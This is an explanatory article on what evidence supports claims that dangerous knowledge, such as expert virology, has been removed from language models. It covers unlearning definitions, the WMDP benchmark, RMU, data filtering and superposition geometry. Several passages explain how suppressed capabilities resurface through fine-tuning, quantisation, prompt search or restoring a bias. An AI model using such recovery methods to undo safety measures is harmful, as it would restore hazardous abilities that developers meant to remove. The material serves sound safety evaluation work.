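# Evidence standards for certifying removal of dangerous capabilities from neural networks

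## What it means to say a capability has been removed

Large language models learn from text, and some of what they learn could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and screen both what users send and what the models return. Sometimes they also claim that a model no longer has a dangerous capability, or never acquired it. Such a removal claim states that a given model lacks a given capability, and is made to someone who must decide whether to accept it. Capability here means the ability to perform a stated type of task, at a stated level, under stated conditions of use. There is little agreement about what evidence the person deciding should ask for. In their survey *Unlearning Imperative*, Kang, Bui and colleagues (2025) found no widely accepted standard for measuring or verifying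 unlearning, the practice of changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities.

Suppose a developer releases a model for anyone to download and says that it no longer has expert virology knowledge. The developer might mean that the model refuses virology questions, that it answers them incorrectly, that it did badly on one particular exam, or that its training data included no virology papers. Each is a natural reading, but they leave a malicious downloader in very different positions. For example, people can often get a model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse by changing the prompt, but no prompt can make it recall a paper it was never trained on.

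Published claims can be just as loose. *The WMDP Benchmark*, a Center for AI Safety web page announcing a new unlearning method, contrasted safeguards that only teach a model to withhold knowledge with methods that "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". Its evidence was that the model scored at the level of random guessing on a test and that attempts to trick it into answering failed. Whether such evidence supports the word "altogether" depends on what removal is, which in turn depends on how a model holds knowledge.

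### Weights, training and access

A language model is a neural network, which computes its results using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network turns the tokens into lists of numbers called activations and passes them to the next layer, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, but the activations exist only while the model is processing a particular text. No block of weights is dedicated to virology, for example, partly because of superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

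Pretraining sets the network's weights by having it predict the next token over a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the same process on much less text, for purposes such as making the model follow instructions, refuse certain requests, or learn a speciality. For example, in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and the heaviest fine-tuning they then applied used about 300 million tokens.

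Who can fine-tune a model depends on who has the weights. Many providers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send text in and get text back. These providers can filter the traffic and change or withdraw the model. With open weights, customers have the file itself. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the defining difficulty for open-weight safety is that anyone downstream can modify the model arbitrarily and no developer can recall the copies. The distinction is not always sharp, since some providers also sell fine-tuning through their interface, but it matters more than any other fact about a deployment when assessing a claim that an ability is gone.

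### Erasing a person's data and erasing an ability

Much of the vocabulary for claims of removal comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and they may exercise it after a company has trained a model on the data. The company could train a new model without that person's records, but for a large model this can cost millions of dollars and take weeks, according to Kang and colleagues. Computer scientists therefore looked for a faster, less expensive way to get the same result.

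The theory they built is precise. Call the training data $D$. The forget set $S$ is the material the model should lose, and the retain set, $D \setminus S$, is everything it should keep. The ideal result is whatever the training procedure $A$ would have produced from the retain set alone, and that model serves as the reference model. An unlearning procedure $U$ starts from the original model and tries to imitate the reference. Because training involves chance, the comparison is between probabilities. In the definition that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take from earlier work, $U$ succeeds to within $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

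$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. With both numbers close to zero, someone holding the finished weights could hardly tell whether the developer had retrained or taken the shortcut.

Checking that a model behaves like one retrained without the deleted data is a good test for removing one person's records, but a poor test for removing a dangerous ability. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on many circles and a few stars, where the forget set contains two circles and one star. A model retrained without those three examples fails only on the star. It still recognises the two circles because it learned what circles look like from the others. By the privacy standard, an unlearned model that does the same is a complete success. Similarly, a developer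 could delete a virology paper's entire influence and leave the model's knowledge of virology intact if other papers in the training data make the same points.

Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the privacy problem "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the harder problem, where the reference is a model that never trained on any example of the behaviour. They write $S^{\text{full}}$ for the complete set of such examples, so the target is $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, and the forget set $S$ is only a sample of $S^{\text{full}}$. They concede that in practice nobody may be able to list $S^{\text{full}}$. They also exclude very general abilities, such as edge detection in images, because these arise from so many kinds of data that there is no natural subset to leave out. This limits removal claims, since knowledge of the virology literature has a plausible reference model but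 the ability to troubleshoot a failing experiment may not.

The two problems also need different tests. A membership inference attack, a standard privacy check, tests whether a particular document was in the training data. A model can pass this check for every document in the forget set and still retain its knowledge of the subject.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would go further and reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a specified dataset. A request to forget bomb-making requires someone to decide whether ordinary chemistry goes too, which is a policy choice that no dataset settles. Their terminology is cleaner, but most researchers use "unlearning" for both dataset deletion and requests of this kind, and are unlikely to stop. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) traces misunderstandings about legal compliance to treating the removal of data's influence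 and the suppression of outputs as one goal. Even a target that sounds definite can be hard to turn into a forget set. Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, tried to make models stop reproducing particular songs and books. They found that the choice of passages to forget determined both what the model could lose and what else the unlearning damaged.

### Four states

The reference model from the privacy work also applies here, but for a capability it is a comparable model trained without any of the hazardous material. Four words can have fixed meanings relative to this model.

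- *Removed*: the model has no more of the ability than a reference model that never learned it.
- *Suppressed*: the weights still hold what the ability needs, but normal use does not express it.
- *Degraded*: performance has fallen but remains above that of a reference model that never learned the ability.
- *Hidden*: the ability appears only under conditions that the tests did not include.

These four categories can overlap. "Removed" and "degraded" compare a model with its reference, "suppressed" describes the weights, and "hidden" describes the relation between a model and the tests someone has run. A suppressed ability is also hidden if the testers stuck to normal use. Once someone tests more aggressively, it is no longer hidden, though it is still suppressed.

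The 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* uses a similar scale with three levels: behavioural suppression, weakened knowledge, and true forgetting, where the model behaves as if trained from scratch without the forget set. It describes true forgetting in large models as an open challenge. The scale has no level for hidden abilities, which is reasonable because it describes models. But a reviewer sees test results, and needs a term for abilities the tests may have missed.

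### WMDP and the use of proxies

Sorting a model into one of these states requires measuring its dangerous knowledge, but an exam on how to build a weapon would itself be a hazard. The standard compromise is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), introduced by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It contains 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. (The first release had 4,157, a figure that still appears on the Center for AI Safety's page.) Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to produce.

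Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels: general science that a model should keep, a middle band that includes expert-level virology, and directly dangerous information that nobody should publish. WMDP tests the middle band, with questions about knowledge that precedes, is closely related to, or forms part of the dangerous information. The theory is that a model without the middle band will also lack most of the dangerous information. The team found some evidence for this when they tested a model on 122 biology questions they had set aside as too sensitive to release. Its accuracy on these was close to its accuracy on the public questions both before and after unlearning.

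According to "The WMDP Benchmark", a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to put the facts together into a plan, but a low score means that the model likely lacks the knowledge. Removal claims rely on this second inference, which holds for a model that nobody has tampered with but does not obviously hold for one that somebody has just modified to get a low score. Yoon and colleagues class WMDP as a measure of capability suppression because lowering a model's score on dangerous subjects does not correspond to deleting any well-defined part of its training data.

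### Four test cases

The first case is a model whose provider has added a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before every conversation, forbidding it to discuss virology. The weights have not changed, so the ability is suppressed rather than removed. *SoK* (2025), a systematic review of unlearning methods, counts interventions on a model's input among those that aim at suppression. Such an instruction may still be useful to a provider with closed weights, but it is useless to a developer who publishes the weights, because it is not part of the file and a downloader can leave it out. A reviewer who tested the model only through the provider's website would also have to call the ability hidden.

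Training a model to give wrong answers does change its weights, but a score well below chance is evidence that the capability has been suppressed rather than removed. Blind guessing on a four-option test gives about 25%. A model that scores 5% on a long test must have information about which answers are right, because it could not avoid them so reliably through ignorance. Yoon and colleagues make the general point that lower scores are not always better, because a model that had never seen the forget set would still get some things right.

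A more careful developer would teach the model particular falsehoods, so that its score was near 25% and looked like ignorance. This is hard to do. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite some 24,000 biology papers with false content and mixed the results into training. They found no convincing improvement over leaving the papers out, and in their filtered models the false papers often raised the score. They suspect that the text made the model familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions.

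The third model never saw the virology material but learns it quickly when someone supplies it. Under the definition, this ability counts as removed, though more exactly it was never there. A regulator may reasonably worry that a few hours of fine-tuning could make the model an expert in virology, but that concerns a different quantity, the recovery cost, which is the data, training steps or money needed to bring an ability up to a stated level. A model can have nothing left to recover and still need little training to learn the material. Relearning tests therefore check whether it learns *faster than the reference model does*, which would count against removal. A model that lacks the knowledge can also be slow to acquire it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text.

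When O'Brien and colleagues gave the same models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the questions. They lacked the knowledge but could still use it when it was supplied. The claim that the capability is absent is therefore true only in closed-book use, so the definition of a capability should include the conditions of use.

The last case is a model that keeps about half its score, for which "degraded" seems the obvious word. The fraction kept depends on the baseline used. Li and colleagues applied an older unlearning method, SCRUB, to Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model of seven billion parameters, and its accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 43.8%. The model kept about two thirds of its original score, but just under half of its margin over the 25% that guessing would give, which fell from 38.7 points to 18.8.

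The right comparison for the damaged Zephyr is a reference model, a twin trained on filtered data, which may score better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% on the same set of questions, so the damaged Zephyr did slightly worse than a rule that involves no biology. It might retain half its virology knowledge, or it might retain none and be decent at taking tests. Without the twin's score, we cannot tell which is true. Nor can we rule out suppression from the damaged Zephyr's score, since a model may retain all its original knowledge but express only half of it.

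### How developers try to remove a capability

One common approach to unlearning reverses ordinary training. Ordinary training computes a loss, a number that is large when the model predicts badly, and uses its gradient to adjust the weights so that the loss shrinks. Gradient-based unlearning adjusts the weights so that the loss on the forget set grows. On its own this badly damages the model, so developers add a term that keeps the loss on the retain set small, and often a penalty for moving far from the original weights. Most such methods can be written as a weighted sum of these three terms (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*). A popular refinement, negative preference optimisation, changes the weights less for an example as the model becomes less likely to produce it. A typical weakness of these methods is that they target particular strings of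 words. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss work in which the model stopped producing the target sentence but produced paraphrases of it, because lowering the probability of one output raises the probability of others.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, leaves the outputs alone and goes after the activations. (The Center for AI Safety's page calls the early version CUT.) Li and colleagues, who developed it alongside WMDP, pick one layer of the network and compare the activations there in two copies of the model, the original, which stays frozen, and the one they are changing. They draw a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ once and keep it. On hazardous text, the forget loss pulls the activations for every token towards a large multiple of that meaningless direction:

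$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\left\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ is the changing model's activation at token $t$, $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$, and $c$ sets how large the multiple is. On harmless text, the retain loss holds the activations to what they were in the frozen original:

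$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\left\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the retain loss. After training, the later layers receive noise when the subject is hazardous and the usual signal otherwise.

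RMU worked well on its own terms. Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The damage to other knowledge was concentrated in related subjects, and the model lost much of the introductory virology that MMLU covers. RMU changes only three layers of the network, which led Li and colleagues to remark that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Although the paper's abstract refers to removal, this remark suggests that the method's own inventors were unsure whether the knowledge had been removed or suppressed. Both the method and the benchmark are still in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests its new technique on WMDP and treats RMU as the method to beat.

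Pretraining data filtering avoids the problem by removing hazardous material before the model is first trained. Software does the filtering because nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents. O'Brien and colleagues built a blocklist of technical terms that passed about nine in ten documents without further review. In the full pipeline, a small trained classifier then screened the rest, while a stricter variant discarded everything the blocklist caught. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training. The researchers also trained an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data, which allowed a rare direct comparison between models trained with and without the material. A developer who discovers the problem late would have to pretrain again to use this method. It also depends on the filter catching nearly everything.

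Some newer methods are designed to control where in the network hazardous knowledge ends up when some hazardous text gets through filtering. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. In one experiment this was one attention head out of 32 and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer's feed-forward block. When the model trains on text labelled hazardous, only the reserved part is updated. When it trains on text labelled safe, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled text updates the whole network, though in practice what the model learns from hazardous unlabelled text tends to end up in the reserved part. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The results so far come from small models, the largest with 254 million parameters.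 In these models, the method removed biology knowledge more cleanly than filtering did when the labels contained errors.

### The five parts of a removal claim

The open-weight model developer's claim that its model "no longer has expert virology knowledge" cannot be checked as it stands, because it does not specify the ability, the level, the version of the model, the adversary's resources, or the period for which the claim should hold. Xu and colleagues give a comparable list for unlearning requests in general, covering the target, the parts of the system in scope, the access that testers assume, the thresholds for success, and the time horizon.

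A removal claim should define the ability's boundary and the conditions of use. The boundary needs defining because virology overlaps with both vaccine design and general cell biology. The conditions should include whether the user can supply documents, since the filtered models failed closed-book tests but passed open-book ones. The claim should also give the level of remaining ability as a number, with something to compare it to. "Near chance" is a common choice but a poor one, because a test-taking trick can substantially raise a model's score on WMDP. The score of a reference model is a better comparison where one exists.

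The version matters because developers keep changing models after testing them, by fine-tuning them again or by compressing them. One way to compress a model is quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which quantisation alone, with no hostile intent, restored information that researchers had assumed was removed. A claim that holds for the tested model may therefore not hold for the compressed copy that most people will download.

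The adversary's resources probably cause the most misunderstanding. When Li and colleagues tested RMU's resistance to attack, they ran an automated search for prompts that would extract an answer. The search succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. They excluded fine-tuning after unlearning from their threat model, since a provider with closed weights can apply unlearning immediately before deployment. That assumption is sensible for a company that keeps its weights, but it makes the result almost irrelevant to the developer in the example, whose users can fine-tune as much as they like. The experiment supports a removal claim only for adversaries who can prompt the model but don't have its weights.

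When developers claim that a capability has been removed, they most often leave out the period the claim covers. A provider with closed weights can promise to retest every few months and withdraw the model if the capability is found. Open weights stay in circulation while attack methods improve and computing gets cheaper, so a claim that was true on the day of release can become false even if the model hasn't changed.

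With all five in place, the virology claim might read as follows (the figures are invented): "On a named set of expert questions, with no documents supplied, the weights published on 1 March and the two compressed versions published with them score no higher than a twin model trained without virology papers. This remains true after someone with 100 million tokens of public virology text and $10,000 to spend on computing fine-tunes them using any method published within two years of release." This claim is much narrower than the original, and an outsider with a modest budget could prove it wrong. Xu and colleagues insist that developers set the thresholds before judging success and leave the requested scope unchanged afterwards, so that a developer whose compressed version fails the test cannot drop it from the claim and report a pass.

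## How overlapping features limit clean removal

A developer who wants to remove virology from a trained model has to edit weights that the model also uses for vaccine design and cell biology. How much damage this does depends on how the network represents features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French" or "this passage concerns a virus". Interpretability researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in a layer's activations. The further the activations extend along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. If all these directions were perpendicular to each other, a developer could delete one feature without affecting the rest. But a layer with 2,000 dimensions has room for only 2,000 perpendicular directions, and a language model probably uses many more features than that.

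### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network to find out what happens when the features outnumber the dimensions. It takes a list $x$ of feature values, compresses it to a shorter list $h$, and tries to rebuild the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h + b)$$

Each column of the matrix $W$ is the direction assigned to one feature. The bias $b$ adds a fixed number to each output, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training penalises errors in $x'$, more heavily for features the researchers marked as important. The features are sparse, meaning each is zero on most inputs. Most features of language are probably sparse too, since few sentences concern any particular virus.

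With two dimensions for five features, the network stored more features when they were sparser. When they were not sparse, it gave the two most important features a dimension each and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

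The ReLU lets the network store two features in opposite directions. Suppose feature A points up an axis and feature B points down it. An input containing only A puts $+1$ on the axis, so the output for A is $+1$. The output for B would be $-1$, but the ReLU turns it into zero, which removes the interference without changing the output for A. If A and B are both present, they cancel and the arrangement fails, but sparse features seldom occur together. A negative bias helps when directions overlap slightly, because it pushes small false outputs below zero, and the ReLU then removes them. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

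Larger networks can also store features along directions that are almost at right angles to each other. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a wide layer could in principle hold a vast number of features, each overlapping a little with many others.

It is less certain that large language models work this way. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and four years later the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition a hypothesis. Researchers originally proposed it partly because single neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. This is weak evidence, because a network can produce the same mixed responses with perpendicular feature directions if those directions do not line up with its neurons, as Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature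 Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break activations into many candidate features, do not settle the question either. Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests even though their directions had barely moved from a random starting point.

For removal claims, it matters more whether *related* features overlap, and there is some direct evidence that they do. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models align related features instead of keeping them nearly perpendicular, although it tested a fairly small set. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) offers a reason: when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that interference strengthens the signal. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes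 incidental interference, where features share dimensions for lack of room, from structural interference, where the sharing reflects the structure of the data. In its example, a network puts rock, paper and scissors in one shared subspace and heads and tails in another.

A wider network would probably reduce incidental overlap between unrelated features, such as one for virology and one for medieval poetry. It would probably not reduce structural overlap, which occurs between features that share content. For example, a feature for what makes a virus spread may overlap with one for how to vaccinate against it, and more dimensions would not obviously separate the two.

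### What it costs to remove one direction

Suppose a developer must keep feature A and remove feature B. Let $u$ and $v$ be their directions, each of length one, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when they are at right angles, 1 when they coincide and $-1$ when they are opposite. The simplest edit deletes whatever part of the activations lies along $v$, using the projection $P = I - vv^{\mathsf T}$. This removes B completely, but it also removes the part of A that lay along $v$. The squared length of A that survives is

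$$\lVert Pu\rVert^2 = 1-\rho^2.$$

A better edit exists. An oblique projection also sends $v$ to zero, but it does so at a slant, chosen so that $u$ stays exactly where it was. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that such a map exists whenever A and B do not lie on the same line, and that it has an unavoidable price. Write $u = \rho v + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,s$, where $s$ is a direction of length one at right angles to $v$. The edit wipes out the $\rho v$ part and must still return the whole of $u$, so it has to rebuild A from the small part along $s$. This requires $Ps = u/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The norm of the map, which is the largest factor by which it stretches any activation, is therefore at least

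$$\lVert P\rVert \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

| Overlap between A and B (ρ, either sign) | Share of A's squared length left by simple projection | Smallest possible stretch if A must survive intact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 7.1 |
| 1 | 0% | no such map exists |

The stretching matters because other features also have small components along $s$. Suppose $\rho = 0.99$ and a third feature, C, is perpendicular to $v$ and has a cosine of 0.1 with $s$. Before the edit, C's overlap with A is 0.014, which a slightly negative bias would filter out. After the edit, it is 0.71, so any text containing C produces a strong false reading of A in later layers. The stretching also amplifies noise and rounding errors along $s$ sevenfold.

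Settling for an approximate result helps less than one might hope. Suppose the edit may stretch nothing by more than a factor $K$, may leave at most a length $\epsilon$ of B, and may displace A by at most $\delta$. Samanta and colleagues show that

$$\delta + |\rho|\,\epsilon \;\ge\; 1 - K\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.99$ and stretching limited to a factor of two, removing B completely displaces A by at least 72% of its length.

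Developers also have to estimate B's direction from data. A well-known linear method is least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor of a concept's presence can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function, if and only if the average activation is the same with and without the concept. LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations that equalises those averages. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out the direction along which the averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. The result is usually an oblique projection. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept.

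This guarantee is exact, but it covers only linear predictors. If B spreads the activations out symmetrically without moving their average, LEACE changes nothing, and a nonlinear predictor could still detect B from the spread. The later layers of a neural network are nonlinear, so they could detect it too. LEACE also minimises the average change to the activations, but this does not ensure that any particular other feature survives.

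### Hiding a feature in a small network

Samanta and colleagues compared these edits with plain suppression in a network small enough to trace every contribution. The network compresses 16 features into four dimensions, and each feature is present in one input out of ten. In the main experiment, they fixed features A and B in opposite directions so that no linear edit could separate them. They trained the network to reconstruct its inputs, then tried several ways of stopping it from outputting B.

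They measured detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen input containing B gets a higher score for B than a randomly chosen input without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. These are the averages over 30 networks:

| Intervention | Detection of B (AUROC) | Mean squared error on A |
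|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Project out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Divide B's output by 17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Train B's output to stay small | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Projection and LEACE both destroyed detection of B and roughly doubled the error on A. Training B's output to stay small did just as well on B and left A untouched, because it changed only the weights and bias that produce B's output. Anyone judging by this table would choose suppression, even though B's direction in the hidden layer had not changed at all. (Dividing the output by 17 is the mathematically ideal way to satisfy the training penalty when the original output is already optimal. It makes every reading smaller but keeps them in the same order, so detection does not suffer.)

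The signal for B was still present but below the ReLU's threshold. In a separate set of 100 networks with the same geometry, Samanta and colleagues restored a single number, B's bias, to its value before suppression. Average AUROC rose from 0.505 to 0.815. With the alarm threshold set to allow about 1% false positives, the repaired networks detected B in 35.5% of inputs that contained it.

This recovery was partial, and no change to the output could close the whole gap. A bias can reveal differences that the ReLU had flattened to zero, but it cannot change which inputs score higher. When A and B share an axis, some different inputs also produce identical activations. For example, A alone at a strength of 0.3 contributes the same as A at 0.6 with B at 0.3, so nothing computed from the hidden layer can distinguish them.

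One of the paper's controls shows how a reviewer could wrongly conclude that a capability had been recovered. Replacing the ReLU for B's output with an absolute value made the output large again, but mostly on inputs that lacked B. AUROC fell to 0.159, far worse than guessing. A restored output is therefore poor evidence of hidden knowledge unless it is restored on the right inputs.

Suppression did not depend on A and B sharing an axis. When Samanta and colleagues put A and B at right angles, restoring the bias still raised AUROC from 0.504 to 0.811, although B must have overlapped with other features because 16 features had to fit into four dimensions. The shared axis made clean removal harder but did not make suppression easier, because suppression was already easy without it.

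Restoring only the bias, a single number, was also less effective in other network designs. In a network with an extra trainable layer, AUROC was 0.787 before suppression and only 0.538 after the researchers restored the bias. Restoring B's output weights as well brought it to 0.688. In a network that used GELU, a smoother alternative to the ReLU, suppression shrank B's typical output to about a twentieth of its former size but barely changed its AUROC, from 0.853 to 0.851. Comparing outputs with one another, instead of checking whether they were large, still revealed the ability.

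### When the representation itself can change

In the main experiment, Samanta and colleagues froze the encoder, the part of the network that writes features into the hidden layer, so B's direction survived unchanged. When they let the encoder train at the same rate as the rest of the network, B's direction nearly disappeared. Its length fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501. The AUROC of a linear probe, a separate predictor trained to read B from the hidden layer, fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

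B's direction shrank mainly because the other 15 outputs were trained on inputs containing B, not because B's output was penalised. The researchers took networks that had already undergone suppression and trained three copies of each. In the first copy, they trained only the other 15 outputs, on ordinary inputs, and the length of B's direction fell to 0.0025 although nothing penalised B's output. In the second, they did the same but set B to zero in every input, and the direction did not change. In the third, they trained only B's output, and the length fell only to 0.176.

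B occurred independently of the other features, so it was noise as far as their outputs were concerned, and training those outputs to be more accurate wore it away. Samanta and colleagues derive this for a simplified case in which the rest of the network stays fixed. If $e$ is B's direction at its full length, $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B and $n$ is the number of outputs, the error on the retained features is

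$$L(e) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\,e^{\mathsf T}He,$$

where $H$ measures how strongly the retained outputs respond to each direction. Any part of B that disturbs those outputs raises the error, so training shrinks it. A part that does not disturb them can stay indefinitely.

Overlap can therefore help removal, because it makes training favor removing B. But I don't expect this to carry over neatly to dangerous knowledge, because the derivation requires B to be independent of everything the developer keeps. Facts about how a virus spreads help predict ordinary text about vaccines and epidemics. When features are correlated like this, training on the retained material can favor keeping part of B.

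Even in the favourable case, a more flexible probe built from decision trees still detected B with an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Adding noise a tenth as large as the typical activation reduced this to 0.502, so the remaining signal was weak. Chance level, 0.5, may not be the right target for removal, since even a network that never learned B would pass on some information about its inputs.

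The experiments are limited because their target is a known input that the researchers can switch on and off, which nobody can do with virology in a language model. Restoring the bias also requires a saved copy of the earlier network. Opposite directions sometimes arise without anyone imposing them. They appeared in 13 of 240 runs when A and B occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when A and B never occurred together. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that unlearning in large language models follows the same dynamics.

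Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, found a similar division in a different kind of small network. The network has two layers and learns to recognise logical clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". Researchers can read each clause directly from the first-layer weights. They erased one clause at a time, tuning each method until the network no longer detected that clause but still detected the others. They then measured how far the weights encoding the erased clause had moved, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated.

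The distance was at most 0.002 after gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the target. It was at most 0.017 after subtracting a task vector, which is the change in weights that extra training on the clause produces. Both methods suppressed the clause but left its encoding almost intact. Distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause, gave a distance of about 1.

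A network trained from scratch would probably arrange its neurons differently anyway, so the distance alone is weak evidence about distillation. Retraining is a better test. When Kodama and colleagues retrained the networks on the full dataset, including the erased clause, every network edited by gradient ascent recognised the clause again, while none of the distilled networks did within 60 passes through the data.

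### Collateral damage in language models

Researchers had long suspected that overlap makes unlearning more damaging in language models too, but earlier experiments varied only the data or the unlearning method. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the model instead. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia, with biology articles making up about 3.7% of the text. The models differed in how much of their training, from none to all, used Shilov and colleagues' method, which steers knowledge of a subject into a small reserved section of the network.

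The researchers kept the reserved section afterwards. They wanted a series of models in which biology was increasingly separate from other subjects, and they confirmed this trend with three measures of the final layer's activations. They then applied the same three unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage to other subjects at the same level of forgetting, defined as a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology text.

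A weighted form of gradient ascent did about a quarter as much damage to the models with the least overlap as to the most entangled model. The ratio was about the same under RMU, although it did very little damage to any of the models. Under weight divergence regularisation, which trains on the retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values, the damage was only 1.3 times lower for the models with the least overlap, and the error ranges overlapped.

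The researchers also checked for damage in medicine, chemistry and earth science, fields close to biology that none of the unlearning methods was designed to protect. Gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage in the most entangled model, while RMU showed no clear pattern.

This is good evidence that overlap causes collateral damage, because the data and methods were the same throughout. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their training procedure may have changed other things besides the overlap. They also measured overlap between whole subjects, not individual feature directions, so the result supports the general idea of entanglement more than superposition in particular. Suppressing knowledge of biology raises the loss on biology text just as removing it does, so the experiment measures the collateral damage from forgetting but not whether the knowledge was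 removed.

Average accuracy can also understate the damage from removal. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that the harm may fall on a small number of retained examples that closely resemble the forgotten ones, so accuracy over the whole retain set would not reveal it. A developer who says that removing virology did no harm should therefore report scores on vaccine questions separately, since a broad exam contains too few of them to noticeably affect the overall score.

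### Editing only the part that does not overlap

If overlap causes the damage, a natural response is to edit only the directions that dangerous and harmless knowledge do not share. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried this on four open-weight models of three to four billion parameters. The method starts with some 2,000 harmless questions, each the counterpart of a dangerous one on the same topic. It runs them through the model, records the activations entering a chosen layer, and finds the smallest set of perpendicular directions that accounts for 95% of their squared size. With those directions as the columns of $V$, the projector $P_\perp = I - VV^{\mathsf T}$ deletes them, and the method passes every change to the layer's weights through this projector:

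$$W' = W + \Delta W\,P_\perp$$

For any activation $h$ that lies within the protected directions, $P_\perp h = 0$, so $W'h = Wh$ and the layer's output is unchanged. The output can change for a harmless activation that lies partly outside these directions, but on average the edit can affect only 5% of the activation's squared size.

In the layers that Ronchetti edited, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average. That seems to leave plenty of room, but free dimensions are useful only if the dangerous activations extend into them. We can split a dangerous activation into a part inside the protected directions and a part outside:

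$$h = h_\parallel + h_\perp, \qquad W'h = Wh + \Delta W\,h_\perp$$

The edit can change only $h_\perp$, because the guarantee that protects harmless knowledge also protects $h_\parallel$. If a dangerous feature had a cosine of 0.9 with a protected direction, at least 81% of its squared length would be protected from the edit. The method must leave in place whatever the dangerous ability shares with the harmless one, which could be most of the dangerous ability when the subject is truly dual-use.

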